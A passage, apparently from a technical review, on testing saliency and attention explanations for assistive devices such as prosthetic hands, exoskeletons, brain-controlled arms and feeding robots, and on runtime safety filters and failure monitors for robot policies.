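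However, the last column shows that the four decoders differ. If electrode 1 comes loose, B works normally, A stops closing the hand, and D opens it, so the user could drop a hot drink. The manufacturer therefore also needs to test the loss of each electrode. A loose electrode may pick up electrical interference instead of producing no signal, so the test should include both faults.

Removing electrode 1 and retraining the decoder shows that the device can do without that electrode, because the new decoder would put all its weight on electrode 2 and work just as well. It doesn't show what the existing decoder would do if electrode 1 failed during use.

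### Explaining muscle signals for prosthetic hands

Gozzi, Malandri and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for myo-controlled prosthesis*, describe their work as the first to apply explanation methods to this problem. They used recordings from their colleagues' earlier study, in which 11 people with no history of neuromuscular disease made eight hand and wrist movements. Each person wore ten electrodes, six in a ring near the elbow and four further down the forearm. The researchers trained separate networks for each person, which identified about 93% of the movements correctly. They then averaged Grad-CAM maps over time to score the electrodes.

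The maps exposed a mistake in the records. For bending the wrist, they highlighted electrodes 1, 7 and 10, which the electrode diagram placed over the muscles that straighten it. For straightening the wrist, they highlighted electrodes that the diagram placed over the muscles that bend it. The colleagues who had placed the electrodes then found that the diagram showed a layout from an earlier hardware test.

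This is a useful check on the records. But the raw signals showed the same mismatch, so a plot of signal strength might have been enough to catch it. The mistake didn't affect the decoder, which received the signals by channel number and never used the diagram.

Gozzi and colleagues conclude that their networks rely on meaningful muscle activity rather than noise. Their evidence is mostly that the maps look plausible. The maps were brightest where the signals were strongest, and the strongest signals come from the muscles that make the movement. A method that only highlighted strong signals would produce similar maps, so these maps still need the weight-randomisation test.

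The researchers then trained new networks with only the six electrodes near the elbow. Accuracy was 93.1%, not significantly different from accuracy with all ten. The four discarded electrodes included number 9, which ranked highest for straightening the wrist, and two of the top three for bending it. So, as in the two-electrode example, a high score didn't mean that the device needed the electrode.

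In *EMGCipher*, Lee, Jiang and Zhao found a similar pattern in 10 people with intact arms, using 16 electrodes and 41 gestures. Average accuracy was 85.7%, and leaving out any one electrode lowered it by at most 1.1 percentage points. The electrodes with the highest scores differed from person to person.

*EMGCipher* also scored 11 measurements calculated from each signal. One of the three highest-scoring was the Willison amplitude, which counts how often the signal jumps by more than a set amount. Leaving it out raised accuracy for all ten people, from 87.5% to 89.7% on average. The paper presents the scores as consistent with these tests, and the measurement clearly influenced the decoder, but the score alone did not show that the influence was harmful.

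Anatomy is also an uncertain guide to which electrodes a decoder should use. *Muscle Anatomy-aware Geometric Deep Learning for sEMG-based Gesture Decoding* (2025) shows maps from one session with one person. For straightening the wrist, the ten highest-scoring electrodes all lay over the muscles that straighten it. For bending the wrist, the paper reports that three of the top ten lay over those same muscles, although four of the ten also appear in its list for straightening. People often tense opposing muscles to steady a joint, so it may be reasonable for the decoder to use these electrodes for bending. The engineer could test this by asking the user to bend the wrist loosely and then firmly.

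### From intact arms to amputees

Gozzi and colleagues suggest that their six-electrode layout would suit more amputees, who have less skin available for electrodes, but they did not test it on amputees. This omission is common in research on muscle signals. *Intact-to-Amputee Transfer in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (Odeyemi and Zhang, 2026) reports that only 162 of the 1,077 studies in its systematic review included amputees. Surgeons may have moved or removed some of an amputee's muscles, and the remaining ones may have shrunk. Amputees also can't see or feel the hand movement they are attempting.

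Odeyemi and Zhang tested decoders on 11 people who had lost a hand and part of the forearm. They measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over about 50 movements. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed movements and false detections. Without labelled recordings from the new user, the decoders scored about 0.02, close to chance. A related decoder had scored about 0.2 on new users with intact arms.

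A decoder trained on 40 people with intact arms and ten amputees scored 0.78 when it was given three recordings of each movement from a new user, who was also an amputee. A simple statistical classifier that used only the new user's recordings scored 0.59. Data from healthy volunteers therefore helps with training, but a decoder that works for them may not work at all for an amputee until it has that person's data.

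The average also hides the result for participant 7, for whom the two methods scored only 0.14 and 0.13. Del Pup, Tentori and Atzori (2026), in *Multimodal Surface EMG Hand Gesture Recognition Using Query-Based Transformers for Prosthetic Control*, excluded participants 6 and 7 of the same dataset because their arms had too little room for all 12 electrodes. Odeyemi and Zhang list 12 electrodes for everyone. If some of those channels were blank, they might have contributed to participant 7's low scores, but they can't be the whole explanation, because participant 6 scored 0.81. A saliency map for each participant could show whether the decoder was responding to a blank channel.

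Del Pup and colleagues raised accuracy from 52% to 80% for the remaining nine amputees in that dataset by adding accelerometers, which measure how the arm moves and tilts. A gain this large suggests the decoder relied heavily on arm motion. That could be a problem at home, where a user may make the same grip while reaching up, bending down or carrying a bag.

Motion sensors can still help when movements vary. Andreas and colleagues found that combining sensor types improved decoding across 74 everyday tasks, though their 35 participants had no disabilities. The engineer can check whether arm motion causes errors in a particular prosthesis by calculating the accelerometers' share of the saliency, then asking the user to repeat each grip with the arm in several positions.

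### Gait sensors for exoskeletons

An exoskeleton has to recognise stairs and slopes in time to adjust its help. *Deep learning for human locomotion analysis in lower-limb exoskeletons* (2025) tested eight types of network on a public dataset of 21 able-bodied people who walked on level ground, ramps and stairs. Using motion sensors alone, the best network recognised the terrain with 94% accuracy for people who were not in its training data. Adding muscle signals did not improve the results.

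The researchers used SHAP to rank the motion sensors. The foot sensor ranked highest, followed by those on the thigh, shin and trunk. They then trained networks with one to four sensors, adding them in that order. Three sensors did about as well as four, so the exoskeleton could probably do without the trunk sensor.

This is a weak test of the ranking, because the researchers added the sensors only in the order SHAP gave. The foot, shin and trunk together might have done equally well. Testing all 15 combinations of the four sensors would settle this.

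The analysis was also offline, so no exoskeleton responded to the network's output. The network classifies half a second of walking at a time, so 94% accuracy means an error about every eight seconds on average. The safety team would want to know whether these errors cluster at the first stair and which sensors the network relies on there.

The ranking may not apply to patients either. Someone who drags a foot after a stroke may not lift it at a stair in the way the network was trained to recognize. *Altered Neuromuscular Time–Frequency Organization During Sit-to-Walk in Parkinson's Disease* applied SHAP and Grad-CAM to patients' leg-muscle signals, but to distinguish patients from healthy people, not to control a device.

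### Brain signals for a robotic arm

A brain-controlled arm can appear to respond to imagined movements when it is responding to the user's eye movements. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied relevance propagation to LaBraM, a large network trained on brain recordings from the scalp. They first checked the method on heartbeat detection, where the relevance maps should highlight the electrodes closest to the heart because its electrical signal is strongest there. The maps correctly highlighted the lowest electrode at the back of the head.

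The researchers then trained the network to tell whether a person was clenching, or imagining clenching, the left or right fist. Most of the trained versions did little better than chance on new people, and their maps highlighted electrodes near the eyes. A target had appeared on the left or right of a screen, so eye movements could have revealed which fist it was.

Only two of the five versions that fine-tuned the whole pretrained network exceeded 70% accuracy. Even their maps highlighted electrodes closer to brain areas linked with eye movement than to those linked with the hand. A robotic arm with such a decoder might move left whenever the user looked left. To test for this, the engineer can ask the user to look left while imagining a movement of the right hand, and vice versa.

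The maps also sometimes had opposite signs in different training runs, even when the pattern was otherwise the same. An electrode that seemed to count toward "left" in one run could seem to count against it in another, so the sign is unreliable evidence of how the decoder uses a signal.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that LaBraM's maps for other movement tasks did peak over the expected brain areas, while those of another network, BrainOmni, spread across the scalp. The maps therefore depend on the network, the task and the training data, so a manufacturer can't reuse a published map as evidence for its own device.

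*EEG-MFTNet* (2026) checked its maps by deleting electrodes, but used the session with the highest accuracy and made the maps only from correctly classified trials. A safety team should also examine the least accurate sessions and the misclassified trials, since unwanted movements are more likely there.

### Shared control

On many assistive devices, the user and the policy both contribute to the movement. A simple wheelchair controller might blend their commands:

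$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the policy's share of the control. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the user steers straight ahead while the policy steers 20 degrees left, the chair turns 6 degrees left.

The share may itself depend on the sensors. Gao and colleagues describe wheelchairs that take more control when they detect that the user is tired or less engaged. If the user's command stays the same, the effect of a small change in a sensor reading $x$ is

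$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = \lambda\,\frac{\partial a_{\text{policy}}}{\partial x} + (a_{\text{policy}} - a_{\text{user}})\,\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial x}$$

A saliency map of the policy covers only the first term. Suppose a loose heart-rate sensor makes the user seem exhausted, and $\lambda$ jumps to 0.8. The chair now turns 16 degrees left instead of 6, although the policy's command hasn't changed. The policy may not receive the heart rate, in which case no saliency map of the policy could show the cause.

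The engineer should compute the saliency map for the final motor command, including the rule that blends the user's command with the policy's. The device should log both commands and the blending weight $\lambda$ separately. Otherwise, an investigator won't be able to tell whether the user or the policy steered the chair into a wall.

Some devices switch control completely instead of blending it. In Nanavati and colleagues' home trial, the user steered the feeding arm himself when face detection was unreliable. A saliency map of the policy can't explain the movements he made or his decision to take over, which depended on what he saw and how much he trusted the arm.

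### When the user adapts too

A user can hide a policy's error by compensating for it. If the feeding arm always brings the spoon too far to the left, the user may learn to lean left. The food then reaches the mouth and the success rate stays high, but the spoon could hit the user's face on a day when a stiff neck keeps them from leaning. Engineers should record the movement of the user's head as well as the spoon's, and repeat the test with a mannequin that doesn't lean.

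The device may be learning at the same time. Suppose that after each attempt the user corrects a fraction $u$ of the remaining error $e$, and the device corrects a fraction $d$:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-u-d)\,e_t$$

If the user and the decoder each correct half of an error, it disappears at once. If each corrects 90%, the next error is 80% as large in the opposite direction, and the error takes many attempts to die out. If each corrects the whole error, they overshoot by the same amount every time and never settle. Real users and decoders are less regular than this, but the calculation shows why a device that adapts well to recorded data can still be unstable with a live user.

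Updating the decoder between sessions is safer because the user can get used to a fixed version. After each update, the earlier saliency maps describe a decoder that the device no longer uses. The manufacturer should store each version with its maps and repeat a short set of tests before the new version controls the device.

### Sweat, fatigue and re-fitting

Gao and colleagues list muscle fatigue, electrode movement and changes in the skin's electrical resistance as reasons muscle signals become less reliable over time. Sweat can cause such changes in resistance. Andreas and colleagues found that fatigue, recording time and body weight affected how accurately their network decoded hand movements. They also cite an earlier study in which fatigue lowered gesture-decoding performance by 7%.

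Taking a device off and putting it back on can shift every electrode. Gozzi and colleagues found that the important electrodes differed between people and between sessions with the same person, and that the change was often to an adjacent electrode. When two people straightened their wrists, the most important signals came from electrodes 4 and 9 for one and 5 and 9 for the other. Electrodes 4 and 5 are adjacent, so small differences in placement or anatomy could explain this.

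A shift can also change what the scores mean while leaving them almost unchanged. If a sleeve rotates by one electrode, electrode 4 lies where electrode 5 used to be, so a decoder that still relies on electrode 4 is responding to different muscle activity. The engineer should record each electrode's position on the arm at every fitting and report scores by position as well as by electrode number.

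Software can't yet reliably measure electrode shift from the muscle signals. *Improving the clinical utility of lower-limb surface electromyography (sEMG)* (2026) tested this on leg muscles, and the estimates were within 1 cm of the true shift in only 17.3% of cases for one everyday movement and 15.5% for another. Marking the skin or photographing each fitting would be a simple alternative.

Retraining on new data can restore accuracy. Gozzi and colleagues adjusted a network with data from a person's second session and reached 97% to 98% accuracy, about the same as when they trained and tested within one session. The process took about ten minutes, but they tried it with only one person.

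Implanted electrodes might need less recalibration. Lee, Cubillos and colleagues tested the same decoder settings over several months in one amputee and one monkey, who controlled virtual fingers (*Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration*, 2026). A stable signal would also make saliency maps from different months easier to compare.

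### Validation for each user

The engineers first need a baseline for each user. They can record the same movements several times without removing the device, calculate each electrode's share of the saliency, and compare two recordings with

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |h_1(c) - h_2(c)|$$

where $h_1(c)$ and $h_2(c)$ are channel $c$'s shares. $D$ is the fraction of the saliency that has moved to other channels.

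Suppose $D$ is usually about 5% within one fitting but 25% after the user takes the prosthesis off and puts it on again. If grouping the electrodes by muscle region reduces the 25% to 7%, the saliency has mostly moved between neighbouring electrodes. If $D$ stays at 25%, the decoder is probably responding to different muscles, and the engineers should find out why before the user relies on it. They should repeat the comparison on several days, with the user both rested and tired, and have the user put the device on without expert help, as they would at home.

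A decoder can rely on the same wrong signal every day, so a stable profile isn't enough. In each session, the engineers also have to measure how often the device makes a movement the user didn't intend and how it behaves when an electrode fails.

A second baseline is a simpler decoder trained on the same person's data. With one recording of each movement, Odeyemi and Zhang's network beat the simple classifier for only 7 of the 11 amputees. With three recordings, it did so for all 11, though the difference was negligible for participant 7. If a network does no better than the simpler decoder for a particular user, the simpler decoder is the better choice because engineers can inspect it more easily.

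The number of users tested limits what the manufacturer can claim, just as the number of shirts did for the feeding arm. If a decoder fails for 1 of 11 users tested, the true proportion of users it fails for could be as high as 36%, at 95% confidence.

Healthy volunteers can help find wiring mistakes, software faults and misplaced electrodes before anyone with a disability takes part. But the final tests need people who will use the device, including those with short residual limbs, involuntary movements or an uneven gait. These users are the most likely to produce signals unlike those in the decoder's training data. The manufacturer should report each person's results separately, because an average could hide the fact that the device doesn't work for someone.

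## Using attention signals to stop or correct a robot while it moves

The tests described so far are run before a device reaches its users or after a fault. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a robot while it works and can stop or correct it, and it has only a fraction of a second to respond. Perturbation maps take too long to compute in that time, but attention weights are fast enough for a monitor to use them to correct a movement or raise an alarm.

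### How the KNOWS filter works

In June 2026, Park and colleagues presented KNOWS, a safety filter built on the single attention head they had picked out in π0.5. It alters the robot's commands without retraining the policy:

1. At the start of a run, a segmentation model outlines every movable object, and the program uses depth images to fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around each one. It then updates each ellipsoid's position 20 times a second, but not its shape.
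2. Each time the policy runs, the program reads how much attention the action tokens give to each patch of the fixed camera's image.
3. It credits each object with attention from the patches it covers, adds this up over several recent readings, and divides the total by the object's area in the image. Without the division, a large tray could outscore a small cup just by covering more patches.
4. If the top object leads the next one by a set margin, the program takes it as the target and treats every other object as an obstacle. If the lead is smaller, it treats everything as an obstacle.
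5. It changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping the gripper clear of the obstacles.

The last step uses a control barrier function. This is a number $h$ that stays positive while the robot is safe, together with a rule that limits how fast it may fall towards zero. In KNOWS, $h$ is the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and an obstacle's, measured along a direction $n$:

$$h = n \cdot (c_{\text{grip}} - c_{\text{obs}}) - r_{\text{grip}}(n) - r_{\text{obs}}(n), \qquad h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

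Here $c_{\text{grip}}$ and $c_{\text{obs}}$ are the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, and $r_{\text{grip}}(n)$ and $r_{\text{obs}}(n)$ are how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre along $n$. Suppose the centres are 150 mm apart, and the gripper and a cup extend 60 mm and 50 mm towards each other, leaving a 40 mm gap. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the gripper may close the gap by at most 10 mm in the next step and 7.5 mm in the one after, so it slows down as it approaches and never touches the cup.

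At each step, a solver looks for the movement closest to the policy's command that satisfies a linear approximation of this rule for every obstacle. If no such movement exists, the arm stops. The solver does not change the command to open or close the gripper.

Park and colleagues call the result a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee. It depends on accurate object positions and on a lower-level controller that carries out each command exactly. The rule also has no term for the obstacle's own movement. The filter took an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors, and the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds, so some steps may well overrun.

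### Collisions with moving obstacles

The researchers tested KNOWS in simulation on four sets of LIBERO tasks, with an added obstacle that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. They compared KNOWS with the unfiltered policy and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Task set | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Collisions, KNOWS | Success without collision, fixed obstacle | Success without collision, KNOWS |
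|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5 | 62.0 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 54.5 |
| Object | 48.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 40.0 | 70.5 |
| Goal | 90.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 | 9.5 | 63.5 |
| Long | 82.0 | 80.5 | 34.0 | 18.5 | 34.5 |

The average collision rate fell from 71% with the fixed-obstacle filter to 27% with KNOWS, but a robot that hits something in 14% to 34% of runs is not safe to use near a person.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from attention. KNOWS uses attention to identify the target and also tracks where the objects go, while the baseline, a fixed-obstacle filter, does neither. Tracking alone might explain most of the difference, since a filter can't prevent many collisions by keeping the robot away from where an obstacle used to be. A fairer test would give both filters the same tracker and vary only how they identify the target. When the obstacles stayed still, the fixed-obstacle filter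 had fewer collisions than KNOWS in seven of eight comparisons, helped by exact positions from the simulator.

Tracking can work without attention. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter in which a vision-language model names one hazard at the start, and the program then follows it by the movement of its pixels. Averaged over six simulated conditions, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3% with the filter. This lower rate is close to that of KNOWS, but the obstacles moved differently, and Agarwal counted any disturbance that shifted the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision.

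Agarwal also tested the filter on a physical arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

KNOWS has the advantage of guarding every tracked object, so it doesn't depend on naming the right hazard. In 6 of 624 simulated runs in one condition, Agarwal's naming model chose a wrong phrase and the filter guarded a different object.

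KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues report occasional collisions involving the robot's elbow and upper arm. Agarwal added ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm, which lowered the collision rate with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2%. A feeding arm's forearm may pass close to the user's chest, so it needs the same protection.

### When the target is a person's mouth

KNOWS allows the robot to touch its target, which is reasonable for a cup, but the hypothetical feeding arm's target is a person's mouth. If the filter identifies the target correctly, it removes the mouth from the obstacle list and doesn't limit how fast or how far the spoon goes in. If the segmentation model outlines the whole head as one object, the filter also stops treating the eyes and cheeks as obstacles.

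Misreading the target could be worse. If the attention score is highest for a caregiver's hand wiping the user's chin, the filter would no longer treat the hand as an obstacle and would steer the spoon away from the mouth. The default of treating everything as an obstacle helps only when the top two scores are close, so it wouldn't prevent this error if the hand scored well above everything else.

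The default could also cause a problem if the reading became ambiguous while the spoon was in the mouth. The filter would then treat the mouth as an obstacle, and $h$ would be negative because the two ellipsoids overlap. At $h = -30$ mm and $\gamma = 0.25$, the rule requires $h$ to rise to at least −22.5 mm in one step. The filter would pull the spoon out at 15 cm a second along $n$, which may not be the line along which it entered.

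A safer design would never let an attention reading remove a person from the obstacle list. A separate face detector could define a narrow corridor to the lips, with limits on speed and force inside it. Attention could only make the robot more cautious, for example by stopping the arm when the attention reading and the face detector give different positions for the mouth.

The choice of head also needs more evidence. The four runs used to choose it came from one set of similar tasks, and a filter with perfect information prevented any collisions, so they show little about how the head behaves on other tasks or when a run goes wrong. KNOWS did worst on the long tasks, where it hit stationary obstacles in 39.5% to 45.5% of runs, compared with 14% to 32% for the baseline. These rates don't show how many collisions came from a misread target.

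The filter can only avoid objects that its segmentation model outlines. Park and colleagues trained that model to find objects a robot can pick up, so a manufacturer would have to extend it to hands and faces. Accuracy is also an obstacle, because Agarwal's tracker misplaced a moving hazard by almost 5 cm and the feeding arm's engineers allow the spoon to shift by only 6 mm.

### Attention as a warning of failure

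Attention might also show that a run is about to fail. Park and colleagues recorded the same attention head during 80 simulated runs of long tasks, 36 of which failed. They used the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well attention on the target separated failed runs from successful ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

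Total attention on the target early in the run was the best of five statistics, with an AUC of 0.93. Measured over the whole run, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.78. Early attention relative to the object's size had an AUC of 0.89 for the target but only 0.55 for the place where the object was supposed to go. The signal therefore seems to depend on whether attention is on the right object, not just on how concentrated it is.

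With so few runs, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.87 to 0.99 for the true AUC, and choosing the best of five statistics makes the estimate optimistic. The early period ended when the robot picked up the first object or after a third of the run, whichever came first. If that means a third of the run's actual length, a live monitor couldn't detect when the period ended. The researchers also didn't set an alarm threshold and test it on new runs.

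In Yang and Mokalla's study of the same policy, a probe for the direction of the next movement predicted failure better than attention did, which suggests that attention isn't the best internal signal. The probe had this advantage only when it was trained with real directions instead of random labels, so adding another classifier doesn't alone explain the result. Probes for the state of the gripper were weaker.

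*Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for robots that follow written directions through a building. The alarm uses three of a model's 1,024 attention heads. During a good run, the attention in these heads moves along the instruction as the robot advances. The program measures how widely the attention is spread and raises an alarm if the spread stays above 95% of its recent average for nine steps in a row.

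On routes from the unseen test set, the attention alarm detected 41.9% of the runs that left the path, with false alarms in 9.6% of good runs. A simple check for whether the robot had stopped making progress detected 29.6%, with 5.9% false alarms. The attention alarm detected more of the runs that left the path, but it still missed more than half of them.

If the spread of attention doesn't change, it stays at 100% of its average, which is above the 95% threshold, so the alarm goes off after nine steps. Some detections may therefore reflect how long a lost robot keeps wandering.

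The alarm is also slow. The model runs about once every three seconds on the physical robot, so nine steps take almost half a minute. In the test data, a robot that left the path typically spent only nine or ten steps off it before the recording ended.

### Detectors that do not use attention

Most recent failure detectors rely on signals other than attention. *SAFE* (2025), a common baseline, trains a small network on a VLA's internal activity from successful and failed runs, without needing to identify which image region or attention head matters.

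*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that does not need failed runs. It raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are unusually uncertain. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the policy's internal activity looks unfamiliar or if consecutive action chunks differ too much in their actions for the same future moments.

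Whether a system requires both signals or accepts either one greatly affects how many failures it catches and how many false alarms it gives. Suppose two independent signals each catch 80% of failures and give false alarms in 10% of good runs. Requiring both catches 64% of failures, with false alarms in 1% of good runs, while accepting either catches 96%, with false alarms in 19%. Real signals are rarely independent, so the actual difference is usually smaller.

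Seligmann and colleagues tested their detector on six physical tasks with two policies. It increased computing time by only 1.3% to 2.2%. Its area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across tasks and policies. The detector can miss a robot that confidently ignores an instruction, because neither signal is then unusual. The researchers warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

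None of these tests compares attention with the alternatives on the same runs. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 on LIBERO for a check made before the robot starts to move, and 0.82 for a version of *SAFE*. The 0.93 for attention is similar, but it comes from different tasks and far too few runs to rank the methods.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested failure monitors on simulated self-driving cars. ThirdEye, which checks a driving network's heatmaps for unusual changes, caught 88% of failures, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Measuring the disagreement among five separately trained networks caught 94% of failures, and 78% of those warnings were correct. This is a poor result for heatmaps as alarms, although the networks behind the two methods weren't identical and running five copies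 of a VLA with billions of parameters would take a lot of compute.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

Even when a monitor correctly predicts a failure, the robot still needs a way to respond. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) trained small networks to predict whether a VLA's proposed movement would break a safety rule, such as knocking over another object. The networks separated dangerous from safe movements with an AUC of up to 0.864 across movements pooled from many situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking 16 possible movements from the same situation.

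A network that never saw the proposed movement also scored 0.864 on the pooled test. The networks had mostly learned which situations were dangerous, which is little help in choosing a safe movement. Bolla did not test attention, but the AUC of 0.93 in Park and colleagues' study has the same limitation. It measures how well good runs can be separated from bad ones, but doesn't show how to correct a bad one.

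Trying out each movement in advance in an exact copy of the simulator raised π0.5's share of safe runs on long tasks from 70.5% to 94%. This required very accurate object positions, and on one set of tasks a typical error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the gain. When the policy's first choice was unsafe, trying out the alternatives took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot needed an answer every quarter of a second.

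In more than 40% of the situations where the first choice was unsafe, all 64 movements sampled from the policy were unsafe. The robot then needs a fallback that doesn't come from the policy. In Bolla's tests, two simple fallbacks provided most of the benefit: lifting the gripper straight up, or lifting it up and away from the nearest object. On a feeding arm, lifting the spoon while it is in the user's mouth would push it against the upper teeth, so each device needs its own fallback.

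### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are real:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $D$ is the share of failures that the monitor detects, and $F$ is the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Suppose 1 run in 100 fails, and the monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, 10 fail and the monitor detects 9 of them. It also raises 99 false alarms in the 990 successful runs, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, come from runs that fail.

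| Runs that fail | False alarms in successful runs | Share of alarms that are real, at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |

Alarms look more reliable in published tests than they would be in use, because researchers choose tasks on which the robot often fails. In Jeong and colleagues' unseen test set, the robot left the path in 44% of runs, so about 77% of the alarms would be real. If the robot left the path in only 1% of runs, about 4% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

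A false alarm may be acceptable if the robot's response is harmless. Someone who eats 90 mouthfuls a day would experience about nine needless stops with a 10% false-alarm rate. That could be acceptable for preventing an eye injury if each stop is a one-second pause well away from the face, but not if each stop leaves the spoon between the user's teeth.

The false-alarm rate must also be calculated per run rather than per query. If each of the 75 queries in a 30-second run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 53% of good runs would have at least one.

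### Validating the monitor

The manufacturer should test the monitor on tasks, users and rooms that were not used to build it. Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small network on a VLA's internal activity from before each failure began. They scored it by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The score fell from 67.8% on familiar simulated tasks to 39% on simulated tasks that needed a new skill, and from 47.6% to 25.8% on a physical robot. Random alarms would score at most 20%, so the network was only slightly better than chance on new physical tasks.

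The threshold has to be fixed before the final test. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a monitor in use has only one. Setting it from successful runs alone, as Römer and colleagues do, can limit false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate on both successful and failed runs, and accept a threshold only if it meets separate targets for false alarms and missed failures. For most targets, their procedure found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, which is useful because the manufacturer then knows not to rely on the monitor. When it did accept one, the false-alarm target held on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for two standard methods.

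An alarm must also come early enough for the robot to stop. On the feeding arm, a hazard that appears just after a query may go undetected for 0.4 seconds, until the next query. The policy then takes about 0.24 seconds to compute. Waiting for a second reading to confirm the first would add another 0.4 seconds, and braking might take 0.1. At 10 cm a second, the spoon would travel more than 11 cm in that time, farther than the whole final approach. An attention monitor could therefore catch a problem that develops before the final approach, but protecting against a sudden turn of the head requires a faster sensor and a limit on force.

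Earlier warnings are also less reliable. In the study of self-driving cars, the largest group of networks caught every failure one second ahead but only 84% three seconds ahead. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that, at its most accurate threshold, its alarms came before the average time at which failures began. An average can hide late alarms, so the manufacturer should report the share of failures that the monitor caught with enough time to stop.

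Engineers then have to show that the stopped state is safe. KNOWS holds the arm still, which doesn't help if a person is moving towards it. When Agarwal's solver finds no safe movement, the program carries out the policy's original command, which could be the dangerous one. Jeong and colleagues' robot drives back to its last good position under a separate policy, which collided with something in 10.6% of simulated obstacle-course trials. An exoskeleton that freezes mid-step could make its wearer fall, and a wheelchair shouldn't stop halfway across a road. Engineers should test the stop by triggering it at every stage of the task, including the moments when stopping is most dangerous.

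Every policy update requires a new round of tests. After retraining, head 3 of layer 12 may no longer follow the target, and the filter would not detect the change. *SAFECAST* (2026), which studies failure detection under changed conditions, keeps the policy fixed while training, calibrating and testing its detector, so its results apply to that version of the policy. Podolinsky and colleagues can retrain their detector in 6.8 seconds, but retesting it requires new runs from the updated policy, including failures.

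Changing how a model runs can lower task success even if its weights stay the same. Agarwal made π0.5 faster by removing unused inputs and halving the denoising steps. With the safety filter active and the hazard moving, the collision rate hardly changed, but task success fell by 4.2 percentage points.

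## Testing whether the maps help the people who decide

People decide whether to release a feeding arm, which fault to repair and when to press the stop button, whereas a runtime monitor acts automatically. A map can pass every faithfulness test and still lead these people to a worse decision.

Suppose the feeding arm's map correctly shows that the policy relies mostly on the user's mouth. A safety assessor may take this as the reason for the movement, conclude that the arm "knows" where to put the spoon, and skip the tests with different collars. People also tend to see what they expect. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that when two methods highlight different regions, choosing the one that fits clinical intuition introduces confirmation bias. It also warns that an explanation can strengthen misplaced trust. According to the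 review, a heatmap's opacity and position on the screen can change how a clinician responds, whether or not the heatmap is accurate.

### Experiments with game-playing agents

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which relied on the planted hint pixels. From the videos alone, 35.5% of the students correctly picked the agent with the more robust strategy. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did, while 13 students still did not. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so a second viewing may explain part of the gain.

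In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 students without AI training into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 points in a strategy game, the students predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation assigned to their group.

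At the end, the students described how the agent worked. Only those who had seen both explanations did significantly better than those who had seen neither. The agent was also overly averse to penalties for harming its own side. Eight students noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

The explanations did not reliably improve the predictions. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The students who had both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

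In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in Ms. Pacman, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one image and an explanation. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
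| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

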